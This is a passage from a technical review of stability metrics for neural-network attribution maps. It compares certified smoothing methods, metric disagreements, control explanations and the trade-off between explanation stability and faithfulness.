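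The limit on $A$ supports a weaker guarantee. If $A$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|$, the minimum cosine is $\sqrt{1 - A^2/\|h(x)\|^2}$. If $A$ is larger, the argument gives no guarantee, and the maps may point in opposite directions. $A$ is larger whenever $T$ is below 0.71, which is true of all the reported values for MNIST and ImageNet. The researchers tested 200,000 attacked MNIST images for each setting and found none that violated their bound, but this does not prove that the bound always holds.

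The method is also slow, using 100,000 samples per input and taking about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. Smoothing has some practical value even without the certificate. Under attack on CIFAR-10, it raised the top-k overlap of Integrated Gradients from 47% to 53% for an ordinary network, but slightly lowered it for two of the three specially trained networks.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels instead of the similarity between whole maps. Their method has three steps:

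1. Add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the image 100 times, and compute a map for each copy.
2. In each map, label the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, test whether one label has a probability above 75%. If the evidence is strong enough, certify that label. Otherwise, give no verdict.

The certificate holds within a Euclidean radius of

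$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\tau$ is the 75% threshold and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Moving the image by less than 0.10 shifts the distribution of noisy copies too little to turn a 75% majority into a minority. The pixel's majority label therefore stays the same for every perturbation of that size, with a stated confidence of 99.9%. This is a guarantee about the majority label over many noisy copies, not about the ordinary map of any single image.

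The certified radius is small: noise of ±0.02 on the same photograph is 45 times as long, and the noise that the certificate uses is about 580 times as long. To cover every perturbation as long as the ±0.02 noise with the same threshold, the certificate's noise would need a standard deviation of 6.6, which would obscure an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The method also discards the sizes of the scores and gives no result for some pixels. Anani and colleagues applied it to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. For maps computed at the level of input pixels on ResNet-18, they could certify the most pixels for RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures the effect on the output. LRP came second. They could certify almost no pixels for the other methods that pass information backwards through the network, including the simple gradient and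 Integrated Gradients.

Coarser maps from the network's final layer had more certifiable pixels. At that layer on ResNet-18, the simple gradient and Guided Backpropagation were among the most certifiable methods, but their maps were nearly constant grid patterns. In a test with four images arranged in a grid, these maps located the right image no better than chance.

A high share of certified pixels can also result from the choice of $K$. Suppose a method returns new random scores every time and $K$ is 5. Each pixel falls outside the top 5% in 95% of the maps, which is well above the 75% threshold. With enough samples, the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant, and the random method would get a perfect score. With $K$ at 50, the procedure would certify no pixels. Anani and colleagues plot the pixels certified as important separately from those certified as unimportant. When $K$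 is small, only the plot of important pixels would reveal the random method's failure.

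## Whether the scores agree on which attribution method is fragile

Different stability scores can rank the same attribution methods differently. Kamath and colleagues, for example, added random sign noise to ImageNet photographs and applied three scores to the maps from six methods on a ResNet-50 network. The scores were top-k overlap; LENS recall, which tolerates small shifts in position; and diverse LENS recall, which also spaces the selected pixels apart. In each cell of the table, the first number is for an ordinarily trained network and the second is for an adversarially trained one.

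| Method | Top-k overlap | LENS recall | Diverse LENS recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Input × gradient | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.86 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.23 → 0.17 | 0.65 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.25 → 0.41 | 0.75 → 0.82 |

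For the ordinary network, top-k overlap and LENS recall rank the six methods in the same order, with the simple gradient first and LRP last. Diverse LENS recall also ranks LRP last, but it puts the simple gradient fourth.

The drop from first to fourth reflects a small difference in score, since the top four diverse scores all lie between 0.83 and 0.87. Two maps with randomly ranked pixels would score about 0.74. The diverse score also reaches further down the ranking for some maps than for others. Each selected pixel rules out its neighbours, so the procedure finds its 1,000 pixels within roughly the top 2,000 when the high-scoring pixels are scattered, but has to go through about 16,000, nearly a third of the image, when they form one solid region.

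Plain LENS recall has a lower chance level for methods whose top pixels are clustered, so the gap between LRP (0.25) and the simple gradient (0.79) may partly reflect how clustered their top pixels are. Top-k overlap has the same chance level for every method, about 0.02, and also ranks LRP last, so LRP's last place is fairly secure.

### The verdict on adversarial training

Adversarial training makes four of the six methods less stable by top-k overlap, but only the simple gradient and input × gradient less stable by either LENS score. Top-k overlap and the LENS scores move in opposite directions for Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. For Integrated Gradients, top-k overlap falls from 0.26 to 0.19, while LENS recall rises from 0.71 to 0.73. All three scores rise for DeepLIFT and LRP.

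The increase in LENS recall for Integrated Gradients is small, and the published averages have no error margins. The GradientSHAP result also calls for some caution because, after adversarial training, its three scores match those of input × gradient to within 0.0001, even though the two methods differ clearly on the ordinary network. Kamath and colleagues do not explain the match.

They conclude that adversarial training makes maps more stable on small datasets but that the advantage disappears on larger ones. In this table, whether it disappears depends on the score. The average top-k overlap of the six methods falls from 0.27 to 0.25, but their average LENS recall rises from 0.66 to 0.72, and the diverse version of that score rises from 0.82 to 0.85.

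How well the scores agree also depends on the network. On the ordinary network, Kendall's tau between the rankings by top-k overlap and LENS recall is 1. On the adversarially trained network it is 0.14, mainly because LRP ranks second by top-k overlap but last by LENS recall. Some of the other disagreements are between methods with almost equal scores.

### Agreement among scores based on distance

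Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity use the same distances, so they should agree more often. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three control explanations. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with a third. For each metric, they averaged each method's scores over the images, then computed Kendall's tau between every pair of metrics.

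Tau between max-sensitivity and average sensitivity was 0.91 and 1.00 for the two ImageNet networks and 0.88 for CIFAR-10. Stassin and colleagues treat metrics with a tau above 0.9 as potentially redundant.

Two scores with a tau of 0.91 can still disagree about which method is best. The reported values fit rankings of 12 maps, which have 66 pairs, so the calculation seems to include the three controls as well as the nine real methods. In that case, 0.91 means that three pairs are in opposite orders, which would happen if the top three methods were reversed. The controls also make agreement easier, because both scores rank a constant map first. If all three reversed pairs were among the real methods, tau for those nine alone would be 0.83.

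Using few perturbations probably increased the agreement too. Stassin and colleagues used ten random draws per image to save computing time, and average sensitivity for one of the slower methods still took about 22 hours with five parallel jobs. With so few draws on large images, the maximum tends to stay close to the mean, but a search for the worst perturbation could make the two scores differ more.

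The two scores agree much less often on tabular data. Pereira and colleagues divided their results for LIME, SHAP and Feature Ablation into 20 groups, according to the model's accuracy and whether all the models had classified the inputs correctly. The two scores rank the three methods identically in only six groups. LIME is the most stable by max-sensitivity in all 20, but Feature Ablation is the most stable by average sensitivity in ten. Across all the groups, the two scores rank 14 of the 60 pairs of methods in opposite orders, giving a tau of 0.53.

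The earlier comparison showed that some of the published maxima and means are inconsistent with each other, but the two scores may also genuinely disagree about which method is fragile. Two of the three model types in the study, random forests and XGBoost, are built from decision trees, whose outputs stay constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jump. An attribution method that measures changes in output can therefore be steady under most perturbations and change sharply under a few.

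Which distance a score uses seems to matter less than whether it takes a maximum or a mean. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* reports that switching between Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distance barely changed its rankings, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.92.

Stassin and colleagues found that the local Lipschitz estimate ranked a Sobel filter, an edge detector that ignores the model, among the most stable methods, while max-sensitivity and average sensitivity ranked it poorly. They consider the Lipschitz result inconsistent with the metric's purpose.

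The result may still be correct. A Sobel filter subtracts neighbouring pixel values, so its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the image, and a method with this property scores well on a Lipschitz ratio. The disagreement with max-sensitivity is surprising, because random noise on a large image has nearly constant length, and dividing by that length should hardly affect the ranking. The disagreement probably comes from different noise settings or scaling of the maps, not from the difference between a distance and a ratio.

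### Agreement between different kinds of score

There is less evidence on whether distance scores agree with scores based on order or position. The studies by Stassin and colleagues and by Pereira and colleagues used only distance-based stability scores. Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, but their only stability score was max-sensitivity.

Stassin and colleagues found no significant correlation between their stability scores and their scores for other properties, such as how concentrated a map is. But their test could detect only strong correlations. With 12 maps and 91 pairs of metrics, a correlation had to be around 0.7 or higher to be significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

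Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, compared max-sensitivity with a very different kind of stability score. They consider models whose predictions stay the same under certain transformations, called symmetries. For example, shifting a recording of a heartbeat in time should not affect its classification. The attribution map should then shift by the same amount. Their equivariance score measures whether it does:

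$$\text{Equiv}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \cos\big(\phi(gx),\; g\,\phi(x)\big),$$

where $G$ is the set of transformations, $gx$ is the transformed input and $g\,\phi(x)$ is the original map after the same transformation. A score of 1 means that the map always moves with the input.

This score and max-sensitivity can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a method is fragile. If a model's output is exactly the same after every shift, its gradient must shift with the input, so the simple gradient gets a perfect equivariance score even if the network has many kinks and the gradient has a very high max-sensitivity. GradientSHAP can fail the equivariance test because it compares the input with random baselines, which do not shift with the input. For some shifted pictures of clothes, the cosine similarity between its maps was only 0.06 to 0.21, although the model's prediction had barely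 changed.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two scores directly by computing both for 1,000 heartbeat recordings. The network was only approximately invariant to shifts, and they computed max-sensitivity over changes of up to 0.02 in each value. A strong negative correlation would mean that the same maps are unstable by both scores.

| Method | Correlation between max-sensitivity and equivariance |
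|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 |
| GradientSHAP | −0.48 |
| Feature Permutation | −0.38 |
| Feature Occlusion | −0.31 |
| Feature Ablation | −0.23 |

The two scores are related in the expected direction, but only weakly. Even for Integrated Gradients, a linear fit on one score accounts for only 38% of the variation in the other, and for Feature Ablation it accounts for 5%. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the two scores complement each other.

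These correlations are across inputs for a single method, so they show whether the scores agree on which inputs have unstable maps, not on which methods are unstable. Suppose method P gets (1, 2, 3) on three inputs under one score and (3, 2, 1) under another, while method Q gets (11, 12, 13) and (13, 12, 11). The correlation within each method is −1, but both scores average 2 for P and 12 for Q, so they agree that P is more stable.

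Gevaert and colleagues also computed correlations between metrics across images for each method, then averaged the correlations. Most correlations were low, and they suggest the metrics may measure different properties. As the example shows, those metrics could still rank the methods similarly. Stassin and colleagues averaged over images before computing correlations, so their results are better evidence about how the metrics rank methods.

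### Testing a metric with control explanations

When two metrics disagree, researchers can test each one on explanations whose correct score is known in advance to see which is wrong. The Fake-CAM test used constant maps for this purpose. Stassin and colleagues used three controls: the Sobel filter, a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image, and a new set of random values for every map.

They expected the central spot, which never changes, to be the most stable and the random values to be among the least stable. Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity matched both expectations, which shows that the scores respond to change in the map as intended.

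In their weight-randomisation test, where a greater change in the map is better, the Sobel filter and the central spot scored badly and the random values scored well. The table combines these findings with results that follow from the definition of equivariance. It also includes a map with the same score for every pixel. The random values are assumed to include both positive and negative numbers.

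| Control | Max-sensitivity | Equivariance to shifts | Response to new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every pixel | Perfect | Perfect | Fails |
| Fixed spot in the centre | Perfect | Near 0 | Fails |
| Edge detector | Poor | Perfect, apart from the borders | Fails |
| New random values each time | Poor | Near 0 | Passes |

No single test rejects all four controls, but the weight-randomisation test and either stability score together do. The randomisation test rejects the first three, and both stability scores reject the random values. This combination gives some protection against useless explanations, but a map that passes both tests may still describe the model incorrectly.

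Gevaert and colleagues generated one random map per image as a control and compared every method with it. This works for metrics that examine a single map, but a stability score needs a second map for the perturbed image. The control is perfectly stable if the evaluator reuses the first random map, and very unstable if the evaluator generates a new one.

The comparison with random maps also depends on the signs of the random values. After scaling to length one, two independently drawn maps of uniform random values between 0 and 1 are about 0.71 apart, because all their scores are positive, while two maps of noise centred on zero are about 1.41 apart. Yeh and colleagues reported a max-sensitivity of 0.86 for the simple gradient on MNIST, so the gradient would look less stable than the uniform noise but considerably more stable than the zero-centred noise. A random control should therefore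 have the same mix of positive and negative scores as the maps under test.

### Repeatability and consistency

A metric based on random perturbations should give similar results each time it is run. Gevaert and colleagues checked this for Sensitivity-n, a faithfulness test that removes random sets of features. They computed it 100 times for each of 256 images and calculated the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared mean divided by the variance. A high ratio means that the metric is repeatable.

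The same calculation works for stability scores. In the earlier ReLU example at (0.5, 0.37), only 1.4% of nearby inputs lie beyond the kink. Each sampled maximum is 1.41 if at least one draw crosses the kink and 0 otherwise. If the chance of at least one crossing is $p$, the signal-to-noise ratio of the maximum is $p/(1-p)$.

| Random draws | Ratio for max-sensitivity | Ratio for average sensitivity |
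|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 16 | 2.8 |

Ten draws are far too few for either score. With 200 draws, max-sensitivity is the more repeatable score because nearly every run finds the same maximum.

A repeatable score can still be inaccurate, because every run can miss the same large changes. Fixing the random seed makes any metric perfectly repeatable without improving the estimate, so a fair test of repeatability uses new perturbations in each run.

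Another test is whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order for every input. Gevaert and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that researchers normally use to measure agreement between human raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that the methods come in the same order for every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than random ones.

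Most of their metrics had fairly low consistency across images, although it was generally higher on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A ranking based on a few images may therefore not hold for the rest of the dataset. Results also did not carry over well between datasets. By most of their metrics, which mainly concern faithfulness, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images, but on MNIST, DeepLIFT won on most images by almost every metric.

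Gevaert and colleagues recommend metrics with a high alpha, but a correct metric may have a low alpha if the true ranking of methods changes between inputs. For example, the simple gradient can be more stable than Integrated Gradients where a network is almost linear and less stable near a kink.

A high alpha can also come from something irrelevant, such as a difference in scale between the methods' maps. Repeating the measurements on each input helps to interpret a low alpha. The metric is noisy if the methods' order changes between runs on the same input, but if it changes only between inputs, the order may really depend on the input.

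### What a combined index conceals

One response to disagreement is to combine several scores into a single number. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes an Explanation Reliability Index. It measures the average change in the map, called the drift $\Delta$, under several kinds of change. It then converts each drift into a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta},$$

so that a map that never changes scores 1. The components cover input noise, redundant features, successive versions of the model during training, and successive steps in time. A fifth covers shifts in the data distribution. The simplest way to combine the first four is to take their mean.

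The paper doesn't give the combined index for its main experiments, but the published drifts are enough to calculate it. The table shows the calculated index for forecasts of Norwegian electricity demand.

| Kind of change | Integrated Gradients: drift | Score | Random maps: drift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 0.998 | 0.50 | 6.356 | 0.14 |
| Redundant features | 0.999 | 0.50 | 5.649 | 0.15 |
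| Time | 0.949 | 0.51 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| Model version | 0.931 | 0.52 | 0.444 | 0.69 |
| Mean | | 0.51 | | 0.49 |

Judged by its mean score, Integrated Gradients is barely more reliable than random maps, even though it drifts less than a sixth as much under input noise. An almost perfect score for stability over time raises the random maps' mean.

The paper warns that a mean can hide a severe failure in one component, and recommends reporting the lowest component as well. Here the lowest scores clearly separate the two methods, at 0.50 for Integrated Gradients and 0.14 for the random maps. The paper also mentions weighted means and suggests weighting the time component more heavily for time series. With a weight of 0.4 on time and 0.2 on each of the others, the random maps score higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.51 for Integrated Gradients.

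Increasing an already large drift also has little effect on the mean. If the random maps' drift under input noise were a hundred times as large, their mean would fall by less than 0.04.

The table of drifts has problems that a combined index would hide. On another dataset, it lists a drift of −0.2885 for SHAP between model versions, but an average distance cannot be negative. In an example in the paper's appendix, the time score of Integrated Gradients in load forecasting is typically about 0.95. The published drift of 0.949 gives a score of only 0.51, so some entries may be scores labelled as drifts. If the time column contains scores, Integrated Gradients is far more stable over time than the random maps, and its mean would be much higher than theirs.

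The index also gives a perfect score to MCIR, a method from the same researchers, which has a drift of exactly zero in every test. The paper says that this follows from how MCIR works, but also describes the method as responsive to both the input and the model. These claims are hard to reconcile, because zero drift over time means that the map is identical at every time step, and zero drift between model versions means that training did not affect it.

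The paper acknowledges that reliability is not enough. In a separate test, it compared four explanations by their stability over time and by how well a linear model could predict the target from their top features. A constant map had a perfect stability score and an $R^2$ of about 0. The gradient multiplied by the input had the lowest stability score, 0.21, and the highest $R^2$, 0.87. The paper suggests combining the index with a requirement that the explanation be useful.

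### Choosing a score after seeing the results

When scores disagree, a researcher can make a method look better by choosing the score after seeing the results. From the table by Kamath and colleagues, a researcher could accurately report LENS recall to show that adversarial training stabilises Integrated Gradients, or top-k overlap to show the opposite.

There are so many possible scores that a researcher can easily do this even unintentionally. Four ways to scale a map, signed or unsigned scores, three radii, five comparisons and a choice between maximum and mean give 240 combinations. Suppose six methods are equally stable and a researcher tries three independent scores. A given method then has a 42% chance of coming first on at least one. Real scores are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but there are also far more than three to choose from.

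Gevaert and colleagues propose a procedure that makes the choice of metrics more systematic:

1. Choose a control explanation, such as a random map or an edge detector.
2. Run many metrics on a small sample of images. Keep those that rank the methods consistently and do not duplicate one another.
3. Compare each attribution method with the control, using a statistical test that pairs the results for each image.
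4. Compare the best methods with one another, and report the share of images on which each one wins.

The ImageNet example used 64 images for the second step and dropped every metric with an alpha below 0.3. The share of images in the last step is useful because a large average difference may come from a minority of images.

An evaluator who follows this procedure may still be tempted to choose a favourable score, because the small sample also shows which methods do well on which metrics. The evaluator could avoid this by choosing the metrics on one set of attribution methods and only then testing a new method. They would also need to fix the perturbation budget and the treatment of the maps before that test.

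Researchers could also publish the attribution maps and the perturbed inputs. Fifty maps of 224 × 224 pixels take about 10 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so this is practical for at least a sample of images. Readers could then compute other scores from the same maps and see whether the ranking of methods changes.

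## Whether greater stability costs faithfulness

Extreme stability can make an explanation less faithful, as constant maps show. Researchers disagree about less extreme cases. Yeh and colleagues argue that moderate smoothing makes maps more stable and more faithful. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more stable, whatever the model.

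### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness with infidelity, the mean squared error between the change in output that a map predicts and the change that the model shows:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random perturbation that the evaluator subtracts from the input. The product $I^\top\phi(x)$ is the sum of each feature's score times the amount removed from that feature. The metric's best possible value is zero.

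Take $f(x) = x_1x_2$ at the input (3, 2), where the output is 6. Setting either feature or both to zero lowers the output by 6. The gradient map, (2, 3), correctly predicts a drop of 6 for each feature alone, but it predicts 12 for both together. Half of that map, (1, 1.5), is the average gradient on the straight line from (0, 0) to the input. It predicts a drop of 3 for each feature alone and 6 for both. The table gives the infidelity of these two maps and of one in between.

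| Map | One feature removed | Both removed | All three removals equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| (1, 1.5) | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| (1.33, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each map is the best of the three in one column. The distribution of perturbations therefore determines which map counts as most faithful.

Yeh and colleagues derive the optimal map for any distribution. Their formula is equivalent to

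$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big],$$

which is a linear regression of the output drops on the perturbations. They show that several familiar methods are optimal for particular distributions, and they use two other distributions to define new methods.

| Perturbation | Optimal explanation |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | Simple gradient |
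| Removal of one feature at a time | Occlusion of single features |
| Replacement of the whole input with a fixed baseline | Any map whose contributions add up to the total change, as in Integrated Gradients |
| Removal of random subsets, with weights from game theory | Shapley values |
| Replacement of the whole input with a noisy baseline | Noisy Baseline (new) |
| Removal of square patches | Square (new) |

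(For occlusion and Shapley values, the match holds after the map is multiplied by the input.)

By contrast, any constant map minimizes max-sensitivity. In the example, a map of zeros has a max-sensitivity of 0 but an infidelity of 36 in every column. Stability and faithfulness do not always conflict, though. The slopes of a linear model never change, so a map of those slopes scores 0 on both metrics.

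Instability can also cause infidelity. Suppose that removing a patch lowers the output by 6 for both an image and a slightly noisy copy, but the map predicts a drop of 10 for one and 2 for the other. The predictions are 8 apart and the true drops are equal, so at least one prediction is wrong by 4 or more. Yeh and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound, showing that if a map changes much faster than the model does, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. Reducing instability might therefore sometimes make a map more faithful.

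### The smoothing theorems

Yeh and colleagues study a general version of SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies of the input,

$$\phi_k(x) = \int \phi(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz,$$

where the kernel $k$ gives the weight of each neighbour $z$. Their Theorem 4.1 is a bound on the max-sensitivity of the smoothed map:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi_k, x, r) \le \int \text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi, z, r)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

The proof relies on every noisy copy moving by the same amount as the input. The change in the average map is therefore the average of the changes at the copies, and each of those changes is at most the max-sensitivity at its copy.

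The right-hand side is an average over the neighbourhood, so smoothing can still make a map less stable at a particular input. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = \max(0, x)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$. With max-sensitivity measured over a radius of 0.1, uniform smoothing over ±0.2 lowers it from 1 to 0.25 at $x = 0.05$ but raises it from 0 to 0.25 at $x = 0.15$, where the jump was just outside the radius. The average over all inputs near the jump still falls by more than a third.

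The theorem applies to unscaled maps, but Yeh and colleagues scale every map to length one in their experiments. Averaging shortens a map when scores cancel, and scaling lengthens it again, so the theorem does not strictly cover the values they report.

They use a function with two features to show how smoothing could also improve faithfulness. The function's gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which implies that the second feature has no effect. But increasing that feature to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Smoothing over a very wide area gives a map close to (0.5, 0.5), which predicts a rise of about 2.

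Theorem 4.2 gives conditions for this kind of improvement:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \text{INFD}(\phi, z)\,k(x,z)\,dz.$$

Each constant is the largest value of a ratio over all inputs $x$. The two ratios share a denominator, the mean squared error of predicting the output drops at $x$ from the neighbours' maps.

- The numerator of $C_1$ is the mean squared difference between the model's output drops at $x$ and at its neighbours. $C_1$ is small when the model is much steadier than the maps.
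- The numerator of $C_2$ is the mean squared error that remains after averaging the neighbours' maps. If half the maps predict 2 too much and half predict 2 too little, the errors cancel and $C_2$ is 0. If they all err by the same amount in the same direction, $C_2$ is 1.

The published theorem requires $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, but this condition is too weak. At $C_1 = 0.5$, the bound's denominator is −0.41, so the upper bound on a mean squared error would be negative. The bound is informative only if $C_1$ is below 1/4.

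The proof discards a term that would make the bound tighter. Keeping that term changes the denominator to $(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$, which is positive for every $C_1$ below 1. The table shows how small $C_2$ must be for each version to guarantee that smoothing lowers infidelity below the neighbourhood average.

| $C_1$ | Largest $C_2$, published bound | Largest $C_2$, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
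| 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | No guarantee | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | No guarantee | 0.09 |

The theorem shows that smoothing can lower infidelity. Yeh and colleagues do not report $C_1$ or $C_2$ for their networks, so whether smoothing does so for a real network has to be judged from the experiments.

### What smoothing did in the experiments

Yeh and colleagues compared maps before and after smoothing on 50 images from each of three datasets. They smoothed the maps using uniform noise of up to ±0.2 per pixel value. For the MNIST maps in the table, they measured infidelity by replacing the digit with a noisy black image. For the other datasets, they multiplied the maps by the input and measured infidelity by removing square patches.

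| Dataset and method | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, simple gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, simple gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

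They conclude that smoothing improved both scores for every method on every dataset, but the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet did not change. The gains in faithfulness were large on MNIST but often tiny elsewhere, and a fall in infidelity from 0.25 to 0.24 on 50 images could be chance. Still, smoothing never raised infidelity in these results, and it usually made the maps much more stable.

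The CIFAR-10 maps may have had little faithfulness to lose. Yeh and colleagues rescale each map to fit the output changes as well as possible, so no map can have a higher infidelity than a map of zeros. The simple gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation have nearly identical infidelities of about 16, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and 2.27 for Square. That similarity would be expected if all three methods did little better than a map of zeros. Dividing each infidelity by that of a map of zeros would show whether they did, but the paper does not report that value.

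The evidence that stability and faithfulness improve together is weaker across methods than before and after smoothing. On ImageNet, Square has the lowest infidelity (0.04) but also the highest max-sensitivity (1.33), close to the 1.41 that two maps at right angles would give. On MNIST, however, Square is best on both scores among the maps multiplied by the input.

Some of Square's instability on ImageNet may come from estimating the map rather than from faithfulness itself. Yeh and colleagues group the pixels into 2 × 2 blocks, which gives 12,544 blocks on a 224 × 224 image, and fit the map to 20,000 random removals. Each removed patch is 10 to 30 pixels wide, so neighbouring blocks nearly always disappear together and the data barely determine how to divide the credit between them. When the regression has no unique solution, Yeh and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of the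 matrix, which they note makes the optimal map much more stable.

They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained one network to rely on a picture of a bird or frog, and another to rely on the caption beside it. Sixteen participants then used explanations to guess whether each network relied on the picture or the caption.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
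| Simple gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimal for removing one half | 0.00 | 88% |

Each participant saw each kind of explanation twice, so each percentage comes from 32 answers. Smoothing lowered infidelity by about a third but added only one correct answer, and accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. The optimal explanation did far better, but it had an advantage because its perturbation removed the left or right half of the input, and participants had to choose between those halves.

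### The case for a trade-off

Tan and Tian prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without further changes. For other models, they prove that combining the model with a kernel gives strictly more robust explanations. They argue that adding the kernel may make explanations less faithful, and prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. They report that experiments with six explanation methods and four network backbones support the theory.

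Concern about this trade-off predates Tan and Tian, who describe themselves as the first to introduce it. In 2021, *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* identified a trade-off between the accuracy and robustness of saliency maps. Yeh and colleagues also discussed the objection that lowering sensitivity might push an explanation towards a meaningless constant.

It is easy to see why SmoothGrad could have such a trade-off. Its map is the exact gradient of a different model,

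$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If no gradient of the original model is longer than $G$, the smoothed map satisfies

$$\|\phi_\sigma(x) - \phi_\sigma(x')\| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{G}{\sigma}\;\|x-x'\|.$$

Doubling the noise halves this limit on the Lipschitz ratio, even for a ReLU network whose own gradient has no such limit. But more noise also tends to move $f_\sigma$ further from $f$, so the map describes the original model less well, even though it still describes the smoothed model perfectly.

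Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found a similar pattern for a different kind of stability. Stronger smoothing made the maps change less when the network was trained on a different sample of data, but it also made them less faithful to the simple gradient.

Making a model robust may not be enough to make its explanations robust. A gradient map can change sharply where the model's output barely changes, because the map depends on the slope, as with $|x|$ near zero. In the ImageNet results of Kamath and colleagues, adversarial training slightly lowered the average top-k overlap, which also suggests that training for robust predictions does not guarantee stable maps by every score.

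### How wide the smoothing is and how large the perturbations are

The two positions are compatible if they concern different amounts of smoothing or different tests of faithfulness. The function $\max(0, x)$ shows how the same smoothing can have opposite effects. The table compares infidelity at $x = 0.05$ for small perturbations of ±0.02, which never reach the kink, and large ones of ±1. Each value is a percentage of the infidelity of a map that always scores the feature zero.

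| Noise $\sigma$ | Largest Lipschitz ratio | Score at 0.05 | Infidelity, small perturbations | Infidelity, large perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unbounded | 1 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.69 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 23% | 45% |

More noise makes the map more stable whether the evaluator tests small or large perturbations. For small perturbations, each increase in stability reduces faithfulness, because the slope around this input is 1. For large perturbations, each increase improves faithfulness. The output changes by 1 when $x$ rises by 1 but only by 0.05 when $x$ falls by 1, so a score of about 0.5 is the best single summary.

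Yeh and colleagues tested large perturbations, such as replacing a whole digit with a nearly black image. These favour smoothing because they move the input far outside the region where the gradient is accurate. Ye compared the smoothed map with the simple gradient, so any change that smoothing made to the map counted as a loss of faithfulness.

Too much smoothing can make the score wrong even for fairly large perturbations. At $x = 1$, perturbations of up to ±0.5 stay on the sloping part of $\max(0, x)$, so the correct score is 1. Noise of 0.1 leaves the score at 1, but noise of 1 lowers it to 0.84 and noise of 10 to 0.54, because the average includes more of the flat part.

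When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Their results show a trade-off like Tan and Tian's beyond the radius where infidelity is lowest. Pixel values in these images normally run from 0 to 1, so noise of up to ±2 overwhelms the digit.

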